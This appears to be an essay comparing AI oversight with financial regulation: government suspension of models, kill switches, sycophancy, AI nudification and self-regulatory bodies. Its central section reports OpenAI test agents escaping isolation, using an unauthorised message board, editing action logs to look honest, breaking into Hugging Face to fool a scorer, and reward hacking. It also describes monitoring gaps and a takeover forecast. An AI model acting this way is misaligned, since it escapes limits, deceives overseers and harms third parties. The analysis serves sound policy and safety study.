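The order took effect within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8.

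Restoring the models took longer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned the next day.

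But the order did not affect other companies' models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the exploit on eight other models and that all eight could write the same code. They included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two OpenAI models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, though other researchers could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order removed very little danger, much as halting trading in a stock on one exchange does little if it still trades on eight others.

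Officials had also tried and failed to stop the model before its release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac. The head of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a clear and fair legal process. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with the model.

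By August the administration had reportedly settled on a framework for the most capable models but had declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. AI companies can't adjust to rules they haven't seen, so by keeping the framework secret the administration gives up one of the main advantages of a central bank. The Bank of England could calm the bond market with small purchases because everyone knew what it had promised to do.

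### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could obey the order because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Customers only send requests. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it. These developers can later take down the download page, but they can't delete the copies people already have. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a recall reaches 99% of them, 100 people still have copies and can easily make more.

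Financial authorities rarely face this problem. Shops will stop accepting an old banknote if a government announces that it is no longer money, but published or stolen model weights work just as well after a ban. Officials could still forbid cloud companies to run a banned model. This would significantly limit use of the largest models, which need expensive computers, but only in countries that cooperate.

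Publishing weights also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model closely, and no single company or government can suddenly take it away from users.

### Rolling back software and winding up a bank

A good reply to Mehta is that hosted AI models may have less need of a lender of last resort, because a developer can take a faulty model offline and restore the previous one. Nobody could restore Lehman Brothers to its condition in 2006. Its creditors were still receiving payments more than a decade after it failed, because the administrators had so many contracts to settle. Willison had a substitute for Fable 5 as soon as it disappeared, and Anthropic had a fix in place within 18 days.

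Rolling back to an older model works if somebody notices the fault in time, the older model doesn't share it, and switching off the faulty model stops the harm. If a bank's AI has approved bad loans for a year, the bank still has those loans after switching it off. If a model has sent money to criminals or put faulty code into other companies' products, restoring the older model won't undo that either.

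Authorities also need to be able to switch the model off without causing too much harm. Suppose a failure would cause 100 units of harm and a shutdown would prevent it. If the shutdown causes 1 unit of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. Once hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the model, a shutdown might cause 50 units, and officials should then wait until failure is more likely than not. Officials would therefore have much less reason to order a shutdown, even though their legal power to do so had not changed.

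Brunnermeier makes a similar argument about trading by AI, and calls circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) and kill switches partly an illusion. Circuit breakers have been useful since the crash of 1987 because they give people time to work out what is going on. But AI traders that understand people better than people understand them could exploit the halts, for example by triggering one to shut out a rival. A kill switch might do even more harm, because AI traders may be doing most of the buying and selling by the time regulators use it, and turning them off could start the collapse that regulators wanted to prevent.

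The worry about exploiting halts depends on AI that its overseers can't understand, which Brunnermeier presents as an extreme scenario worth preparing for. The worry about dependence applies to any AI service that people can't do without, even one its overseers understand. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, the economist Raghuram Rajan doubts that the contest will be so unequal and asks whether it will be humans against AI, or humans with AI on both sides. He also points out that differences between AI models make them less likely to all act together. That would help regulators, as long as the AI they rely on doesn't have the same flaw as the AI they are watching.

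To deal with dependence, Brunnermeier proposes keeping some trading in a separate market without AI, so that regulators could switch off the AI traders and let essential business move there. Brunnermeier also wants central banks to test what would happen if a widely used model suddenly became unavailable. The events of June were only a mild version of that test, because Anthropic's other models kept running and Fable 5 had been out for just three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

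Authorities may also have less time to decide in a future crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten some financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. An AI could sell everything a bank owns before the bank's chief executive answers a call from the head of the Federal Reserve. The Bank of England had about a day and a half between the managers' warnings on Monday evening and its announcement on Wednesday. Switching off Fable 5 took less time, at 4 hours and 38 minutes, but that is still about 28 times the length of a ten-minute crisis.

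Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to set up emergency lending or purchases that start automatically, under rules announced in advance. AI developers could likewise agree beforehand on what would make them suspend a model, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. But it is hard to know what the rules should cover. In 2022 the Bank of England decided to buy inflation-linked bonds only after it saw where the selling was heaviest, and an automatic scheme based on its earlier purchases would have excluded those bonds.

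## Testing the comparison on AI failures so far

The Bank of England could at least see where the selling was heaviest. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that AI developers may be unable to see what has gone wrong at all, in which case they could not fix it by trial and error.

Wentworth's 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, starts from a claim optimists would accept, that developers will probably fix the problems they can see because customers complain and engineers want their products to work. Where trial and error works, people would survive without any special effort, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it fails. According to a reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Wentworth's reasons for expecting failure include a fast takeoff and models that deliberately deceive people. Wentworth also gives more ordinary reasons, which could apply even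 to weak systems.

A fix can hide the problem. Programmers may write programs that fail silently if their manager pays them for every drop in the number of error messages. Training a model on people's ratings can also hide problems, since it rewards any answer in which the raters see nothing wrong.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no test of an engine would have shown what decades of exhaust fumes did to people.

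Developers also train an AI to do whatever they measure. If someone wants an AI's help in deciding how to vote and rewards the advice they find convincing, they will train the AI to convince them, and further trials won't show whether the advice was good.

Critics objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it can work partially. Training on ratings removes some faults and hides others. If it removes enough, it could make the difference between disaster and survival, even though it would never be sufficient alone. Wentworth replied that such in-between cases are rare, because ordinary commercial pressure already deals with problems that are easy to see. Wentworth also thinks trial and error is almost certain to fail for AGI, which a critic pointed out is a separate and much bolder claim.

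*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* puts a rough number on the disagreement. It considers an AI about as capable as a large team of very clever people, trained to accept correction and watched by an extremely careful staff. Its guesses are a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, 50% that deception does, and 70% that confusion about the goal does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Adding ten percentage points to each danger lowers it to about 5%, so the exact figure is unreliable. Wentworth answered that training can reward a model only for looking willing to accept correction, and faking that willingness may be easier than having it.

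The argument is about future systems, but AI has already failed often enough to give some evidence on it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said, which researchers call sycophancy. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

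OpenAI explained the cause within a week. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Training on a measure of user approval had made the model more sycophantic, much as Wentworth would predict.

OpenAI also had a warning before the launch, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. The cause was already known. Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had shown about 18 months earlier that people's ratings sometimes favour flattery over truth.

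Whether the problem returned depends on how broadly one defines it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* also describes a study by Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, of how several generations of chatbots responded to 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of chats. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before, so this figure presumably describes a version the company had thought good enough to keep. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a serious related fault.

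Later models encourage delusions much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, did so in about 6% of chats, and Anthropic's and Google's chatbots improved by similar amounts. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, still did so in 36%. The improvement came through trial and error, though it took more than a year and lawsuits seem to have helped. Platformer concludes that technology companies are more likely to improve a product when somebody might sue them over it.

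Some users wanted to keep the fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Risky mortgages were popular with borrowers for similar reasons.

### Sexualised images and the European ban

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced further restrictions the following week.

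The European Union responded by banning AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers put the ban into the same package that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The package came into force on 27 July 2026, and according to the European Commission, the ban began to apply on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal.

That is fast for a law. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, AI ability would have grown nearly sevenfold by then, but this matters less than usual because the ban covers a use of AI. Using AI to undress somebody in a photograph is the same offence however capable the model is. A rule that depends on a model's size or design would have become much more outdated.

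The 11 months are also misleading because an app called DeepNude was already doing this to photographs of women in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Counting from then, the wait was almost seven and a half years. Lawmakers had the information they needed throughout that time. In January 2026 they also had a well-known company to blame, millions of images in public view, and a bill already on its way through the legislature.

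Nobody can yet tell how well the ban works. It should be fairly effective against app stores and large companies, but it will do less about people who run a published image model on their own computers, because published weights are hard to recall.

### How OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped the isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

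According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) cooperated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An unreleased internal model ran 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before or after the intrusion |
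|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | An outage on the message board set off a security investigation | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
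| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports | 46 after |

OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner (Sabin 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Suppose each of the three signs had an independent 50% chance of getting somebody to stop the test. All three would fail only 12.5% of the time. If the chance was 10%, all three would fail 73% of the time, so the outcome is almost six times as likely under the lower figure. The signs weren't really independent, because one mistaken assumption could have misled every team that looked. But that is hardly reassuring, because adding more teams then wouldn't help much.

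Staff had seen the message board but had not understood what it was for. This fits Wentworth's point about not knowing what to look for better than it fits the idea that the problems were well hidden. But agents also repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their actions so that their work would look honest. Most of these attempts failed, and people learned as much as they did partly because the agents were still bad at hiding what they had done.

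Finding the cause took longer. OpenAI at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had been "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Early reports said that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test, but the outside investigators found that the agents could already work out the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the automatic scorer. They wrongly believed that it would check how they had got their answers, and they hoped to fool it.

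OpenAI also found that its own training may have encouraged this. In one training run, models received rewards after exploiting their environment instead of using the tools they were given, which is ordinary reward hacking. A company that had fixed only its network security would have missed the problem in training.

### Three investigators and six days

The outside investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. According to METR (2026), OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators appreciated the return visits, and the extra data changed their conclusions a great deal.

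Six days was still very little time to read the agents' messages, which numbered more than 70,000 according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Three people working eight hours a day would each have had to read about eight a minute, without looking at any of the agents' other work. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, even though it had taken part in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

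OpenAI also restricted what Cotra's inquiry could examine. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and they could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first signs in May and most of the week after 13 July, in which agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to the company's report. The inquiry therefore covered the attack on another company better than the attack on OpenAI, which may be the more dangerous kind.

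### What OpenAI has changed since July

OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor models' written reasoning more widely, improve alignment training and centralise its response to incidents. On 18 August, before publishing the report, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

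The new monitoring is the most concrete of the promised changes. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports that OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. In July, OpenAI took about a week after the intrusion to realise its own models were responsible. But an alert alone would not have been enough, because staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

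In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says it contained the incident, and it again paused training of its most capable models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with no internet access.

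So a failure of the same general kind happened again within about two months of OpenAI tightening its defences, though it was apparently much smaller and the company reacted sooner. Removing internet access is also a blunter and probably more dependable fix than monitoring how models use it.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In October METR and Redwood said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In November the company agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, assess it from inside, somewhat like bank examiners.

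OpenAI has also been telling other organisations what its agents did to them. It had notified dozens by 25 September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), and more than 100 by late October. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the models are getting worse, because OpenAI is searching through past activity. But some notices came late. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal that an agent had got into a government health statistics site on 18 June.

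### Scoring the three failures

Each failure was weak at a different one of the five links between a failure and a lesson.

| Link | ChatGPT update | Sexualised images | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Within days of release, though testers had doubts earlier | Almost at once | Staff saw signs for six weeks without understanding them |
| Society survives it | Yes | Yes, though victims can't get the images back | Yes, with limited damage |
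| Investigators find the cause | Yes | Yes, it was never in doubt | Partly, after correcting two early explanations |
| Those in charge adopt a fix and keep it | Yes, but slowly for the wider fault | A company limit in weeks, a European law in 11 months | Several fixes in three months, few of them checked by outsiders |
| The fix covers the next danger | Mostly, except at one developer | Too early to say | Not at first, since a model got out again in September |

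The fifth link failed much as it has in finance. OpenAI's report finds that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe, but the company had not applied them to the test. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a staff member says that OpenAI closely monitored agents doing internal work on its coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system without monitoring by default. The trust companies of 1907 were similarly outside safeguards that already existed.

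This also qualifies the success story that opened this comparison, in which OpenAI paused a long-running model, added monitoring and restored access. OpenAI published that account on 20 July, one day before disclosing the Hugging Face incident. The lesson about monitoring was sound, but OpenAI had not applied it in the part of the company where the larger failure was happening.

### Was this fast learning?

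On a favourable reading, people learned a great deal in public from a failure that everybody survived. OpenAI published its report in 46 days, about as long as the Federal Reserve took to review the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, though no American law required OpenAI to publish one. Other companies learned from the failure too. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said the right response was to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

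Most of the same facts also support an unfavourable reading. Staff had three chances to stop the test. Jackson and Ford think the deeper problem is that OpenAI decided who investigated it and what they saw. OpenAI will decide again next time unless the rules change. The Federal Reserve also reviewed itself, but its inspector general then produced a second report, and OpenAI has no equivalent.

Companies under pressure are also not always open about failures. Google did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May until the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).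 The facts are in dispute, but the firings may make other employees more reluctant to report problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares would make the more basic objection that, without the mature theory they say the field lacks, a developer that trains bad behaviour away may not know whether it has removed the cause or only the symptom. If the agents went to such lengths because training had taught them to please a scorer, punishing break-ins could leave that motive in place. OpenAI's plan includes changes to training as well as security, but a falling count of incidents can't show whether those changes change the motive.

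In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus similarly complains that developers deal with AI's problems as an afterthought. That is true, but it is also true of any field that learns from failures, including banking. The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares is harder to answer because it applies even if developers respond to every failure promptly and sincerely.

The favourable reading is right about speed. Within three months OpenAI had found a fault, explained much of it, paused twice and cut off its models' internet access. Few bank regulators have moved as fast. The unfavourable reading has better evidence on depth, because outsiders could neither study the main model nor confirm the repairs. The evidence also supports Wentworth's critics fairly well, because trial and error worked to a degree. People found out a good deal even though problems were hidden, staff did not know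 what to look for and training rewarded the wrong thing.

That degree may not be enough for long. Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking over the AI company. She expected that within about six months, around February 2027, leading agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a company. This is one researcher's judgement, though she had seen more of the evidence than almost anybody outside OpenAI. If she is right, developers may have time for only one more round of fixes like the last.

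One supplier's mistake can also affect several developers at once, a problem that no single developer can fix. The security company Irregular ran both the tests in which Google's model hacked other companies and Meta's test. Irregular said that Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

### Do warning shots move governments?

People soon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, meaning an AI failure serious enough to alert people but limited enough to recover from. Many plans for AI safety count on such an event to make governments act. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) asked whether the attack would finally bring regulation.

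Alignment forums have argued about this for years. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) argues that a shock from AI would probably change little, because the pandemic was a larger shock and changed little. Covid killed millions of people and drew attention to research that makes viruses more dangerous, but governments did not ban that research.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic, so governments had no agreed cause to act on. The United States did eventually restrict funding for the riskiest experiments in May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, though a response that slow would be too late for AI.

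The events of 2026 suggest that the response to an AI failure depends less on how alarming the failure is than on whether officials already have a legal power or a bill they can use. In June, US officials used existing export powers to shut off Anthropic's most capable models within hours because of a technique that had harmed nobody. The European ban needed a scandal, but lawmakers also had a bill they could add it to. The Hugging Face attack was arguably more alarming than either the technique or the scandal, but OpenAI's two pauses after it were the company's own decisions. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

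This fits Romano's point that politicians in a crisis adopt proposals already drafted. The victims also matter, because anyone can understand the harm in a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, whereas Hugging Face lost some internal data and experts needed weeks to agree on why it happened.

Existing AI laws hardly applied to the Hugging Face breach. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, European rules may not have covered the model OpenAI blames either, because it was internal.

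Nearly 1,400 technology workers, including senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US government in July to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI called for mandatory rules and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. These requests are worth taking seriously, but supporting rules in general commits a company to little. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says that the version legislators first passed would have made OpenAI report the July incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Legislators who want a lower reporting threshold therefore already have a draft, and OpenAI could show that it is serious by supporting that draft.

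## Choosing which financial safeguards to adapt for AI

With a lower reporting threshold, outsiders would learn about more AI failures, but only after they had happened. Finance also has safeguards meant to catch trouble earlier or limit the damage, and in 2026 AI companies, officials and researchers worked on AI versions of several of them. These safeguards improve different steps in learning from a failure. They also depend on things that finance has and AI may lack, such as a common unit for measuring losses.

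### A FINRA for AI

The most widely discussed idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must join it to trade securities. Its more than 3,000 members pay for its $1.3 billion budget, and its staff inspect and fine members and can ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm can appeal against a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

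In April, Thomas (2026) proposed the same arrangement for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The arrangement would mainly help with adopting a fix and keeping it. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A major revision often takes a few months. If it takes three months and AI ability doubles every four, ability grows about 1.7-fold during that time, compared with 45-fold during a wait as long as the one for Dodd-Frank. Compulsory membership would also ease the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because its American competitors would have to follow the same rules.

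Google published its own version in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body to test the most capable models before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of distributing a model in the US. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the body in that plan as an independent regulator with industry input.

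Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. But by late August a draft executive order to create one had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By early December Congress had not passed the law that a body with binding rules would need.

Critics worry that such a body would go easy on the companies that pay for it, and FINRA's record partly supports them. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. A consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when the firms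 that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them.

The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few companies. An average FINRA member pays about 0.03% of the budget. If a dozen AI developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about 8%, and the body might hesitate to upset any of them. In April Thomas wanted developers to pay the fees and each to have a seat on the board. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, changed both features in July. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy, and developers would elect a minority of the board. (FINRA's own board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.)

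Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than the others, but much less so when they all dislike the rule, such as a long wait before every release. The Council on Foreign Relations would therefore let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not let them fund whoever defines "safe".

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has nearly the opposite worry, that the government would gradually take over. In the 1930s the head of the SEC wanted stock exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After repeated failures, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Cato thinks a self-regulatory body for AI would also come under more government control, because courts demand closer government supervision when a private body can shut a company out of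 its market. In its view, that supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Cato would instead create several private testing bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. This could improve expertise, but some AI failures involve more than one subject. The Hugging Face attack looked like a security problem until investigators traced part of the cause to training. Cato suggests bodies for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't say which body would handle loss of control.

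Thomas would rather limit when the supervising agency can rewrite the self-regulatory body's rules, and require the agency to give reasons that a court can review. According to Thomas, Congress has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations with advantages in money, speed and expert staff, but has never given an ordinary agency the same advantages, though in theory it could.

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a court case about FINRA. Under the Constitution, officials who exercise real executive power must be appointed by the president or through another process that Congress has approved, and FINRA's are not. This objection is hard for Thomas to answer, because a board that the president cannot remove is one of the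 main attractions of the July design. Requiring the government to approve every rule addresses the separate constitutional problem of giving public power to private bodies, but it doesn't change how officials are appointed.

A body that only published standards and ran voluntary tests would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge, and Hassabis would begin with roughly this kind of body. But voluntary rules do little about a company that doesn't want to follow them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made this point to Kahn's readers and asked for a precise plan for compulsory tests and independent audits. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls.

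### Examiners who work inside the company

Government examiners work full-time inside the largest US banks. They can demand records and question staff, and their agency can order the bank to fix the problems they find. This helps them notice failures and find the causes, because they don't have to wait for the bank to report a problem. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), who ran the Philadelphia Fed for ten years, recommends bank supervision as a model.

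AI evaluators used to see little except the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it uses a model, and evaluators can't check those by testing the model alone.

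In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI made a similar promise, and in November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

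| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Almost any record | Much of what an employee can see | What each agreement covers |
| How long they stay | Permanently | No end date announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| What they can publish | Almost nothing | Reports that Anthropic can't veto | Reports, possibly after a delay that OpenAI requests |
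| What the company can remove | Not applicable | Some sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Power to force a change | Yes, through their agency | None | None |

Bank examiners can force a bank to change, but they must keep their findings confidential, so the public may learn of them only after the bank has failed. The AI evaluators have no power to make a company change, though they can warn the public.

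In METR's November study of Anthropic, its first assessment under the new arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work at OpenAI. These disclosures let readers tell how much they are missing, but readers still have to trust the evaluators' account.

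That makes the evaluators' independence very important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no in September, before the team had started. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges thinks many of these staff would have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied.

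The objection about authority is right, but authority alone achieves little. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, even though its supervisors had the power to act on them. If the supervisors had been free to publish those findings, depositors might have asked questions earlier, but they might also have started the run earlier. AI evaluators can publish with less fear of making the problem worse, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when its users lose confidence in it.

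OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the one it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thinks it has not kept Altman's promise.

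The agreements cover important questions. Apollo Research's team of six will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect a model reasoning about doing so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. But if ability doubles every four months, a model could be twice as capable by the end of Apollo Research's stay, and nobody has promised that the team can come back.

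### Stress tests

A stress test is meant to find a weakness before a crisis exposes it. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans and 12 of capital. The Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession, with unemployment at perhaps 10%, and estimates that the bank would lose 7 on its loans and earn 3 from the rest of its business. Its capital would fall by 4, to 8. The Federal Reserve adds that 4 to a basic minimum of 4.5, so the bank needs roughly 8.5 in normal times. If it has less, it must limit dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds its capital.

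In the first of these tests, in 2009, regulators examined the 19 largest US bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. They published the result for each bank, and the government promised to supply the capital if investors wouldn't. The panic eased, though it is hard to say how much this was due to the published results rather than the government's promise.

Regulators had also tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008, and both companies passed comfortably. The worst scenario they tested was a 13% fall in house prices, but prices fell by about 18%, and the Treasury eventually had to put about $190 billion in cash into them. Suppose a lender has 3 units of capital and loses 0.2 units for each percentage point that house prices fall. It survives a 13% fall, which costs it 2.6 units, but fails after an 18% fall, which costs it 3.6.

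The regulator had based the test on data from years earlier. It also had to publish the model and could change it only through a slow formal process, so the companies always knew exactly what they had to pass. Since the crisis, regulators have generally kept important details of their models private and changed the scenarios every year. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve decided to invite public comment on both the models and the scenarios, which is a partial return to the old approach.

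Harsher versions of the usual scenarios would still have missed the rise in interest rates that hurt Silicon Valley Bank. Choosing scenarios at random makes them harder to prepare for, but it can never test for a danger that nobody put on the list. Suppose examiners have a list of 20 scenarios and a company has prepared for five. If the examiners announce three in advance, the company can prepare for those. If they instead draw three at random on the day, the chance that the company has prepared for all three is below 1%.

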